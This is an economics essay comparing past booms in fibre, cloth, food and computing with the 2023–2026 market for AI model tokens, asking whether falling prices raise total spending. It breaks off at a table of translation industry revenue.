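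Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the long-distance network. At the end of 1997 it used about 10% of the bandwidth, while voice calls and private data lines, which companies leased for their own use, took about 45% each. Internet traffic was doubling every year, private-line traffic was growing by 40% and voice by 10%. At these rates, the total quadruples in four years. Forecasters had overestimated the internet's growth rate and then applied it to the whole network.

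Slow home connections also held back demand, because cheap capacity between cities did little for a household that reached the internet through a phone line. The United States had 2.8 million broadband lines at the end of 1999 and about 27 million four years later.

Coffman and Odlyzko date the telecoms crash to 2000, when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. Once a cable is in the ground, sending more data through it costs almost nothing, so companies with empty fibre had reason to accept very low prices. Odlyzko concluded that people should think of long-haul fibre as a free resource from then on. *The Growth Rate* (2017) reports that traffic growth also slowed substantially in the first decade of the 2000s, though many forecasters had expected traffic to keep doubling every year for a decade or more.

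*Jevons or DWDM?*, a Divergent Compute newsletter article comparing the fibre boom with the AI boom, points out that traffic kept growing through the crash. It rightly argues that this growth could not save companies that had to repay their debts in dollars. But its test, whether revenue grows more than tenfold when the price falls tenfold, is much too strict. At a tenth of the price, revenue rises as long as the quantity sold grows more than tenfold. Whether it rises enough to pay for the network depends on how much capacity companies have built.

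US telecoms revenue rose 31% between 1997 and 2001, from $231 billion to $302 billion, while long-distance demand grew fourfold and GDP grew by almost a quarter. From 1995 to 2003, revenue rose by a little under 60% and GDP by about half, so the industry's share of the economy changed little. These totals include local and mobile calls, and long-distance carriers alone probably did worse. Over the previous 150 years, though, the industry's revenue had grown about two percentage points a year faster than GDP, as the telegraph, the telephone and the mobile phone each brought in new customers.

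### Who created the new uses and who kept the revenue

Cheaper computing and cheaper data transmission both led to new uses, but only computing's industry statistics include most of the spending on those uses. A company that bought a computer to keep its accounts also needed accounting software, and economists count both as spending on computing. When hardware became cheap, the savings helped pay for more programs. Software firms, computer makers and the companies' own programmers created the new uses and received most of the money spent on them.

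Telecoms carriers charged for moving data, whatever the data was for. Other companies created search engines, online shops and video sites, earned money from customers or advertisers, and paid the carriers only for the connection. Some new uses took revenue away from carriers, since an email or an internet call could replace an expensive long-distance call. Carriers also found it hard to charge more than their rivals, because customers gained little from having one company's fibre carry their data instead of another's.

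This explanation depends partly on how one defines an industry. After 2000, computer makers looked more like telecoms carriers, as their sales to US businesses stayed flat while software sales more than doubled. Without software, computing's share of GDP would have shrunk from 2000 to 2016, and communications' share would have grown if it included search, online advertising and streaming video. AI services have the same problem, because a fall in token prices could move revenue from the companies that run models to the companies that build on them, even if total spending on AI stayed the same.

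## Cloth and food: demand that filled up

Cloth, like computing, gained new uses as it got cheaper, but people eventually had most of the cloth they wanted. James Bessen of Boston University built a simple model of this process and fitted it to American data on cotton cloth, steel and cars, covering up to two centuries.

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, starts by asking why industries that once added workers while saving labour later lost them. American cloth mills had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while the number at steelmakers fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Both industries had been saving labour for a century before 1958, but had added workers for most of that time. Output per hour in the cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold.

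### Why early price cuts sell so much more

In the model, a mill worker makes A yards of cloth an hour and earns a wage of w, and competition pushes the price of a yard down to w/A. When output per hour doubles, the price halves and each yard needs half the labour. Employment then rises only if customers buy more than twice as much. For small changes,

percentage change in jobs = (e − 1) × percentage change in output per hour

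where e is the price elasticity of demand. Jobs in this model also track spending, because everything customers pay for cloth goes to the people who make it. If wages are the same everywhere, cloth workers' share of all workers equals cloth's share of all spending. Real mills also pay for raw cotton, machines and profits, so the match is rough, but it makes employment records useful evidence about expenditure shares.

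Bessen derives the elasticity by ranking the possible uses of cloth by how much people would pay for them. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, while curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. At any price, people buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the cloth costs. The example below uses invented numbers, with possible uses for 100 yards in all.

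| Price per yard | Yards bought | Total spending | Elasticity over the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 3 | $48 | |
| $8 | 15 | $120 | 2.3 |
| $4 | 45 | $180 | 1.6 |
| $2 | 75 | $150 | 0.7 |
| $1 | 92 | $92 | 0.3 |
| $0.50 | 98 | $49 | 0.1 |

At $16 almost nobody can justify buying cloth, so the first halving brings in many new buyers and uses. By $1, people already use cloth for nearly everything they want, and further price cuts mostly save them money. Bessen proves that elasticity starts above 1 and ends below 1 when the values of the uses follow any of several common distributions, including the normal and the lognormal. *Automation and jobs*, his shorter article for general readers, describes the same change in wardrobes. The average American adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century, and most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth.

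### The estimates for cloth, steel and cars

Bessen assumed that the value of different uses follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few uses are worth far more than the rest. For each product, he estimated the distribution's centre and spread, and the ceiling on demand. The last column below follows from his estimates of the spread.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Share of the ceiling reached when elasticity falls to 1 |
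|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 24% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 52% |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 70% |

Demand for cloth levels off at about 133 yards per person a year. Price cuts stopped raising cloth's share of spending when people were using only about a quarter of that, so use per person could still quadruple while the share fell. This happened early because some uses of cloth are worth much more than others. The value of cars varies less, so many people started buying them at around the same time, and price cuts kept raising their share of spending until the market was mostly full.

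The curves fit the data very closely, but that is weak evidence, because productivity and consumption both rose for a century or more and many curves would fit two such series. The late elasticities are near zero partly because Bessen assumed a fixed ceiling. The 1810 figure for cloth comes from extending the curve backward, since the data he fitted begin in 1820. The decline in elasticity is better supported, because a simple curve he fitted with no ceiling also shows elasticity falling as productivity rises for all three products.

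The historian Robert Zevin guessed that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth began at around 2.5, according to Bessen's earlier paper *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*. But Zevin thought the early boom came mainly from population growth in the American West, helped by rising incomes and cheaper transport. Bessen's model treats a 10% fall in the price of cloth and a wage that buys 10% more cloth as the same change, so it does not separate the effects of price and income.

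### When demand turned

Bessen doesn't give the year when elasticity fell to 1, but his two sets of curves and his productivity growth rates together imply a date between the 1830s and about 1860 for cloth, and in the 1920s or 1930s for steel. Employment figures in Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966) allow a rough check.

| Year | Cotton textile workers | Share of labour force | Iron and steel workers | Share of labour force |
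|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1830 | 55,000 | 1.3% | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 1860 | 122,000 | 1.1% | 43,000 | 0.4% |
| 1890 | 222,000 | 1.0% | 149,000 | 0.6% |
| 1920 | 450,000 | 1.1% | 460,000 | 1.1% |
| 1950 | 350,000 | 0.5% | 550,000 | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 300,000 | 0.4% | 530,000 | 0.7% |

Cotton's share of the labour force jumped by 1830, partly because weaving moved from homes into mills. It then stayed near 1% for ninety years and fell by more than half after 1920. Steel's share peaked in 1920. Because the labour force was growing, the number of workers kept rising after their share stopped growing, and peaked around 1920 in cotton and 1950 in steel. Bessen puts the peak in car manufacturing jobs nearly a century after the peak in textiles.

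Bessen attributes 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80% of those lost in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand, so imports cannot explain most of these losses. Between 1995 and 2011, though, only about a third of the textile losses came from this, and foreign clothing makers probably caused most of the rest.

### Food and Engel's law

American farms produced 4.6 times as much in 2007 as in 1910 with hardly any increase in total inputs, as Pardey and Alston (2024) show in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*. Output per unit of labour rose 16.7-fold. The population more than tripled over the same period, so output per American rose by less than half. Farming's share of GDP fell from 17.4% in 1910 to 0.8% in 2018.

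The share of American workers employed in agriculture also fell, from 41% in 1900 to 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005).

Part of the reason is that people do not eat much more as they get richer. The nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel noticed in household budgets that richer families spend more on food than poorer ones, but a smaller share of their income. Economists call this Engel's law (US Department of Agriculture, Economic Research Service, *Percent of income spent on food falls as income rises*). The 2024 figures in the agency's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises* fit the law well.

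| US households by income, 2024 | Average spending on food | Share of pre-tax income |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,498 | 33.0% |
| Middle fifth | $9,097 | 12.2% |
| Highest fifth | $16,989 | 6.4% |

The richest fifth of households had about 16 times the income of the poorest fifth and spent about three times as much on food, which implies an income elasticity of roughly 0.4. The true elasticity is probably a little higher, because some households in the poorest fifth are students or retired people living on savings. The extra spending does not buy much extra food, because people with more money often shift to more expensive food and eat out more (USDA Economic Research Service, 2020).

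Something similar happened to the whole country over time. According to Agri Marketing, groceries took 13.7% of Americans' disposable income in 1960 and 5.7% in 2000, while spending on eating out rose from 3.3% to 4.2%. By 2025 groceries had fallen to 4.8% and eating out had reached 4.9%, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. consumers spent 9.7 percent of their disposable personal income on food*. Total food spending has stayed near 10% of income since 2000, but more of it now pays for cooking and service.

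Farmers receive little of that money. Farm products became cheap, and they are now a small part of the cost of products that did not. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy* puts farms at 0.8% of US GDP in 2023, and agriculture, food and related industries together at 5.5%.

### Whether mental work fills up too

Cloth and food support the view that AI services will end up with a small share of the economy. Producers of both became far more efficient and people consumed more than ever, yet each industry's share of spending and jobs shrank. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, limits his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because he thinks markets that AI serves could become saturated after that. Faster progress would bring saturation sooner, since the elasticity of demand depends on how far the price has fallen, not on how long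 the fall took.

On Bessen's curve, the elasticity of demand for cloth fell from 2.13 to 1 as cloth's price fell about ninefold relative to wages. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI at a fixed level of capability falls 94% a year, or about 17-fold. Yet spending on AI has kept growing, so demand for AI must either cover a much wider range of uses than demand for cloth did or be shifting outward as better models make new uses possible.

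Optimists reply that people can only eat and wear so much, but can always use more thinking. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues that "human wants and needs are anything but fixed." AEI's *The end of work not yet maybe not ever* points out that more people make film special effects now than before computers could generate them.

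Even if people's wants are unlimited, any one good's share of the economy can fall. Americans who had enough cloth spent their money on cars, and later on other things. The optimists must also assume that new wants will continue to be for mental work. Such an assumption is more plausible for AI services than it was for cloth, because AI services are a broad category, closer to manufactured goods as a whole. In manufacturing, that breadth delayed saturation, as cars took over from textiles, but did not prevent it. Lebergott's figures put manufacturing at 8.8% of the labour force in 1840, 26.9% in 1920 and 23.2% in 1960, and the share has fallen much further since.

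People's attention also limits demand. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through 240,000 words daily, and most people already have access to far more free text than they will ever read. They may pay for better writing, as richer families pay for better food, but cheaper writing alone will not make them read much more. Demand for services whose output a person has to read, watch or listen to should therefore level off sooner than demand for services whose output a machine can use directly.

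Firms bought most of the cloth and steel in Bessen's data, to make clothes, machines and buildings, and their demand levelled off when their customers' demand did. Bessen's ceiling for steel is 0.68 tons per person a year. Firms also buy a great deal of mental work. Although they don't have personal needs that can be met, as consumers do, their demand for this work could level off in the same way, since a company that can draft a thousand advertisements for the price of one still has the same customers to show them to.

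Demand for other business uses can grow more. A software company can run more tests on its code, and a drug company can examine more candidate molecules, without anybody reading all the results. The limits are what a better product is worth and how quickly people can do the remaining steps, such as trials in patients.

Demand can also come from AI agents, which may call on other models hundreds of times to finish one job. This can raise token use enormously, but whoever pays for the job will pay no more than it is worth to them. Demand from agents therefore removes the limit that human attention places on the number of tokens, but not the limit on total spending. The optimists' reply is strongest for work that machines use directly and whose results keep gaining value as more of it is done, and weak for text and images that people have to look at.

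### The sign to look for

In the invented example, elasticity fell from 2.3 to 1.6 while spending on cloth was still rising, so a falling elasticity is an earlier warning than falling spending. To look for it in AI services, one can follow a single service at constant quality, allow for growth in income and in the number of potential customers, and compare how much purchases rise each time the price halves. If purchases triple, then double, then rise by half, the service is following the same path as cloth, and as light after the 1860s. If a new use appears, the response can recover for a time, as it did repeatedly in computing.

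Total spending is a less reliable guide. It can slow, as spending on tokens recently has, because prices are falling faster, buyers are short of money or fewer new customers are arriving, even if demand is far from full. It can also keep rising after elasticity drops below 1, if incomes and the number of customers grow fast enough.

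## The market for AI model output since 2023

Records of the market for AI output are far better than the surviving records for candles or cotton cloth. Sellers meter output by the token and post their prices, and one large marketplace publishes daily counts of how much each model sold. Even so, nobody has a firm estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI, because the models, customers and uses have changed as quickly as the prices.

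### Two price curves

Buyers can get last year's quality for much less this year. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Korinek and McKelvey's figure for the price of a fixed level of capability, a fall of 94% a year, equals about 280-fold over two years. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the quality-adjusted price fell much more slowly, by about 70% a year, or 11-fold over two years.

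Part of the gap arises because the lowest price at a given test score falls fastest, and many customers pay more than that. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so any company with enough chips can run these open-weight models and sell their output. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score, yet closed models still processed about three quarters of the tokens in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a model already on sale hardly falls. The quality-adjusted price they measure falls because new and better models keep arriving.

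The best AI output available has become more expensive. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, reports that Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its Opus 5. The price of Google's flagship model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Frontier models also generate long reasoning before they answer, and buyers pay for those tokens too. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, contrasts this rising cost with the falling price of a given level of capability. SnipVote's *Jevons Paradox in AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of Dubach's article, reports that the cost of running frontier models at full effort is rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, a range too wide to support much beyond the conclusion that the cost is rising.

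Demirer and colleagues found that throughout 2025 developers paid about $1 per million prompt tokens (the text they send to a model) and between $2 and $4 per million completion tokens (the text it writes back). Over the same period, the quality score of the model that produced the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on a scale where the best model scored just over 0.7. Buyers were therefore getting better models for roughly the same price. In 2026 the average price fell steeply.

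### The size of the market

By July 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) gives US GDP as nearly $32 trillion in the first quarter, so the two companies' revenue came to about 0.3% of GDP. That figure includes sales to customers abroad but leaves out Google and every other seller.

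Revenue from AI model output is growing much faster than spending on lighting ever did. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter.

### Comparing sellers of the same model

Demirer and colleagues took most of their data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection and pay by the token. They collected prices and daily token counts for each model and checked many of their findings against records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter's users are mostly app makers and young technology firms. Neither source covers people who chat with an AI system directly or companies that pay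 for AI by subscription.

Comparing prices and sales across different models gives a misleading elasticity, because better models both cost more and sell more. Open-weight models offer a way around this problem, since more than 20 companies sometimes sell the same model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared these sellers day by day, in 32,539 observations. They regressed the logarithm of tokens sold on the logarithm of price, so the size of the price coefficient is the elasticity. They controlled for each seller's speed, its delay before answering and the longest text it accepts.

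| What the comparison holds constant | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on that date, and each seller's usual sales of that model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The 0.55 estimate is too low, because expensive models tend to be good ones that sell well despite their price. The other two estimates are just above 1, but given their standard errors, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.5. Even if 1.11 were exact, it would not mean that lower prices raise total spending on AI, because it measures how buyers respond to one seller's price.

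Suppose ten companies each sell 100 billion tokens of the same model a day, and one cuts its price by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.11, it sells about 12 billion more tokens. If 8 billion of these come from the other companies' customers, only 4 billion are new demand. If all ten cut their prices by 10%, none takes customers from the others, and total sales rise by about 4%, an elasticity of roughly 0.4. The 8 and 4 billion are invented figures, but some customers always come from other sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower than for a single seller. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a price cut is unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

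An estimate of 1.11 is surprisingly low for identical products. If customers saw the sellers as interchangeable, nearly all of them would switch in response to a small difference in price. Many developers probably do not check prices every day, and OpenRouter's software, which can choose the seller by price and other features, makes some switches for them. The estimate may therefore reflect how slowly buyers adjust as much as how much AI they want.

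Demand could respond much more to lower prices over several years, because companies need time to decide whether to use AI for a job and then to build the product around it. Demirer and colleagues consider the huge growth in token use consistent with a stronger long-run response. The growth could also have come from better models attracting customers regardless of price.

Some product launches suggest that cheap models create new demand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. But when Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash that month, and when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August, use of the other leading models did not visibly fall, so total use seems to have grown. However, xAI subsidised its model heavily, and one popular coding app offered it for free.

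### What different kinds of work pay

Developers buy AI models of very different quality for different jobs. Demirer and colleagues calculated the average score and price of the models used for each kind of work in the 30 days to December 6, 2025. Programming, which accounted for nearly half of all recent tokens, had the highest average score, 0.51, and translation had the lowest, 0.32. The average price per million prompt tokens was $1.40 for improving websites' search rankings, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work.

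Developers mostly used cheap, low-scoring models for translation even though much stronger ones were on sale, which suggests that the cheap models already translated well enough for their purposes. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of the tokens used for programming on OpenRouter halves in about nine weeks as newer models replace it, while its share of translation tokens does not decline with age.

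The price for legal work is harder to interpret. Demirer and colleagues found that legal users adopt new models quickly, as programmers do, so they are not simply staying on old ones. The category also reflects who uses OpenRouter. A start-up sorting thousands of contracts has different needs from a law firm drafting one, and the data exclude large firms that negotiate their own deals with AI providers.

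### OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026

From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenAI offered large discounts on two of its three GPT-5.6 models, the mid-range Terra and the cheap, fast Luna. The most powerful model, Sol, stayed at its list price, so it provides a rough comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol.

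Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's list price by about 80% and Terra's by 20% on July 30. If the discounts were no deeper than that, the implied elasticities would be 1.6 for Luna and 7.7 for Terra. Terra's figure is far too high for total demand for AI, most likely because customers switched models. OpenRouter found that the discounted models gained most of their added share from other companies' models, not from OpenAI's other models.

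The formula given earlier for one competitor's elasticity, s(1−r) + e·r, predicts this, because a model with a small share of the market grows mainly by taking customers from its rivals. Luna and Terra could sell many times more tokens without total use of AI growing. To learn the elasticity of total demand, someone would have to add up the tokens sold by all companies and estimate how many they would have sold without the discounts.

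According to OpenRouter, nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it, which might have been a sign of lasting demand. But the comparison with Sol did not last long either, because on August 21 OpenAI cut Sol's price too, by 20% for input and a third for output, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports.

### Tokens and dollars in 2026

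OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times as many as in the previous year. From early January to late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, while the average price per token fell by 84%. Since early October, weekly spending has not kept up with use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that in a four-week comparison in November, tokens rose by 39% while spending stayed roughly flat.

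OpenRouter serves mainly developers, who can switch models by changing a line of code. Data from Ramp, which processes card and bill payments, covers a broader group. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the data as payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that their average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026.

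Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* puts the price of a million tokens at $10 in early 2024 and $2.50 in March 2025. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that businesses paid $1.15 at a peak in March 2026 and $0.68 by early September, a fall of 41%. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian (2026) reports that the price fell another 21% in a month during the autumn, while spending on AI rose by 1.65% in October. Businesses must therefore have bought over a quarter more tokens for almost the same money.

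Other writers report Ramp's numbers differently. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, says prices fell 43% while tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending rose 4.7-fold, but those increases imply that prices fell 58%. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, gives a fall of 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February. That figure may be a later reading of a revised series.

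Phillips also describes an index from the data company Silicon Data that tracks the average price per million tokens, which peaked at $2.07 in late May and then fell by 54%. The claim in Rogelberg's June article in Fortune that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025 rests on the same index. If Phillips describes it correctly, the average price of a token had doubled as buyers moved to more expensive models. Total spending may well have grown too, but the index does not measure it.

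### Why growth in tokens divided by the fall in price is not an elasticity

The price elasticity of demand cannot be calculated from OpenRouter's totals alone, because price was not the only thing that changed. Better models made new uses possible, more customers arrived, and developers built agents that use far more tokens. Each of these shifts the demand curve outward, as new uses did in computing. If the fall in price had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 2.2 (the logarithm of the 52-fold rise in tokens divided by that of the 6.2-fold fall in price), which would mean that every price cut raises spending a great deal.

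Quite different elasticities can produce the same totals, depending on how much of the growth came from such shifts.

| If the true elasticity was | Cheaper tokens multiplied use by | Everything else multiplied use by | Another 84% price fall, with nothing else changing, would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 12 | cut spending by 31% |
| 1.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | raise spending by 20% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 3.4 | raise spending 2.5-fold |

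The average price is hard to interpret because it depends on which models people buy. In April 2026 businesses paid between $0.07 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and $2.31 for its older GPT-4o, according to Ramp, so moving work from one model to another can change the average more than a price cut. On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. If an open-weight token cost a tenth as much as a closed one and neither price changed, that shift alone would cut the average price by 59%. Part of the drop would be a real saving, since open-weight models improved, and part would come from customers accepting weaker models.

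Agents raise the number of tokens used and lower the average price per token, even if no seller has changed its prices and no customer has responded to a price change. At every step, an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model. This repeated text adds to the token count, but sellers store it, a practice called caching, and charge much less for it. OpenRouter reports that new input costs almost 8 times as much as cached input, and output 28 times as much.

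The answer also depends on the price index, as it did for computers. Dubach reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. Combined with the 1,000-fold, 280-fold and 11-fold price falls above, that growth gives an "elasticity" of 0.8, 1.0 or 2.4, respectively. Google's count also covers all its products, including free ones, whose users pay nothing.

EconoTimes reports that a measure of elasticity based on OpenRouter's data fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. The measure could have fallen without buyers becoming less sensitive to price. It is very high when the price barely moves in a quarter while agents spread quickly, and it falls once prices drop faster or the spread of agents slows. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but the figures do not support that. If tokens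 rise by 39% while spending stays flat, the elasticity calculated in logarithms is 1.

### Redesigned systems and fixed budgets

One argument for high long-run elasticity is that cheap tokens change how developers build software. Galileo Research (2026) credits Zhang and Zhang (2026) with showing that demand for AI is "architecturally elastic". A developer sends the model one short question when tokens are expensive, but once they are cheap, the developer can rebuild the program so that the model plans the job, reads whole files, checks its own answer and retries if it is wrong. The rebuilt program keeps using many times more tokens, but rebuilding takes months, so estimates from daily price changes miss the increase. The December 2026 version of Zhang and Zhang's paper, which has Qiqi Xu as a third author, concentrates on how quickly models lose revenue, so most of the evidence for this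 argument has to come from usage data.

OpenRouter's data do show developers building this way. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens, up from 19% a year earlier. Their conversations with a model averaged 112 turns in October, compared with 6 for people. Agents made only 21% of requests in November but accounted for 54% of spending, so the average agent request used about 14 times as many tokens as other requests and cost about 4 times as much. Spending on agents has grown too, though much less than their token use. The data do not show that cheap tokens caused the redesign, since models also became good enough to work through long tasks.

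New kinds of customer are another reason for optimism. Software engineering accounts for most business spending on AI, but Kharazian found that customer service's share of the spending he could classify grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. The median firm also spent only $16.32 per employee on AI in October, compared with $10,200 for the median firm in the top 1% of spenders. At today's prices, spending would rise sharply if ordinary firms closed even a small part of that gap.

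Sceptics answer that companies set budgets in dollars. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Uber limited its employees' use of AI after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months. Amazon shut down a leaderboard of token use after employees ran pointless tasks to raise their rank. If budgets were fixed, the price elasticity of demand would be exactly 1, and AI's share of GDP would shrink slowly as the economy grew.

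Cheap open-weight models could push the elasticity below 1. Kharazian told Phillips that firms can now "use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done". Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers moving to Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek as their AI bills rose. Closed models still account for nearly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter but only about a quarter of the tokens, so they must cost roughly eight to ten times as much per token. The closed-model companies' revenue can keep growing only if they can maintain that premium.

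There also seems to be a limit to what businesses will pay for better models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports weak uptake of Fable 5, which cost businesses about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol. The report treats that price as a ceiling on what firms will pay for extra performance. This conclusion may be premature, since businesses had used the model only briefly and a better model at the same price might sell. For now, it is consistent with usage on OpenRouter, where most work does not need the strongest model.

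The two sides disagree most about the heaviest users. Fortune (2026), using Ramp's data, reports that the top 1% of spenders, who bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had estimated that the largest customers were unlikely to cut back this year. Ramp noted that many engineers take holidays in August, and the October figure of $10,200, well above the $8,000 recorded for July, supports SemiAnalysis's estimate so far. However, a month or two of data from a few hundred firms is too little to settle the question, and Ramp revises its past figures as late payments arrive.

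Agents have not made businesses' demand for tokens independent of human working hours either. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. The share would have risen if agents were working around the clock. OpenRouter's high figure for agents does not contradict this, because OpenRouter classifies accounts by how they behave, and a person may be closely supervising an account that behaves like an agent. As long as employees start and check the work, the number of employees and their hours limit how many tokens a company can use well.

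### Chip rents and token prices

Renting a chip to run AI models became more expensive in 2026, while the tokens those chips produce became cheaper. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) infers that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge by a growing margin, but the two prices alone don't show this. If better software lets a chip produce three times as many tokens an hour, a company can pay 50% more for the chip and still halve the cost of each token. Caching also lowers the cost per token, because rereading stored text takes much less computing than processing it again.

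Phillips is right to worry about costs, though. Fortune reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Phillips cites Goldman Sachs figures that put the largest American cloud companies on track to invest $800 billion in 2026. That is eight times the yearly revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July. Even with an elasticity above 1, revenue might not grow enough to repay that investment. Fibre companies had this problem when their traffic grew faster than their income.

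Computing power is this market's closest equivalent to the coal Jevons wrote about. His paradox seems to hold for it, because chip rents rose even as suppliers added chips and each chip did more work. However, AI companies rent chips to train their next models as well as to serve paying customers, and investors cover part of the bill, so high rents reflect expected as well as current sales.

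## Translation: the service that became nearly free first

Machine translation was free long before companies began paying for tokens. Babel Fish, one of the first online translation services open to everyone, appeared in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006. Google's 2010 mobile app and its link to Chrome brought in far more users, according to Frey's *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*. Rough translations have been free for about twenty years, and as their quality has improved, the price of a translation good enough to use has fallen.

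### What a page costs

虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, follows four translators in China. High-end written translation paid 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017. The usual rate is now 150 to 200 yuan or less. Jobs at the bottom of the market, where agencies increasingly want someone to correct an AI draft, pay 30 to 40 yuan.

The cost of translating with a model alone has to be estimated. Developers on OpenRouter paid about $0.17 per million input tokens for translation in late 2025. This estimate assumes that output costs $4 per million tokens, the top of the usual range that year, and that a page of 500 Chinese characters (roughly 300 English words) takes 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

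| Who translates the page | Price at 7 yuan to the dollar |
|---|---|
| A professional, high-end work, 2017 | $25 to $36 |
| A professional, usual rate, 2026 | $11 to $14 |
| A person correcting an AI draft, low-end work, 2026 | $2.10 to $2.90 |
| A model alone | $0.002 |

A page corrected by a person costs about a thousand times as much as an uncorrected one. If the model were free, the corrected page would be only about 0.1% cheaper, so further falls in token prices hardly matter to anyone who wants that check. AI is only one reason Chinese translation rates have fallen since 2017. The pandemic also stopped international meetings, foreign companies cut back in China, and too many people had trained as translators.

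Rates have fallen elsewhere too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a machine draft with a human check cost about 40% less than a conventional translation (quoted in Chemjobber, 2023). The discount has since grown. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that one large agency used to pay $5 per minute of video for subtitles and now pays $1.50 per minute for correcting a machine version, so a subtitler has to work more than three times as fast to earn the same amount per hour. Agencies handling legal, financial and academic texts cut their rates per word by about half.

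### A trillion words a month

Google announced in April 2026 that more than a billion people use its translation tools, and that they translate around a trillion words a month. That is up to 1,000 words a month per user, or about one minute of reading a week. Correcting all of these translations, even at the lowest rates in the table, would cost roughly $100 billion a year. The whole language industry earns less than that, so customers would have paid for hardly any of them.

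The market research firm Nimdzi (2026) has the best long record of what customers pay. Its estimates cover translation, interpreting, subtitling, dubbing and related technology worldwide.

| Year | Industry revenue | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $50.0 billion | |
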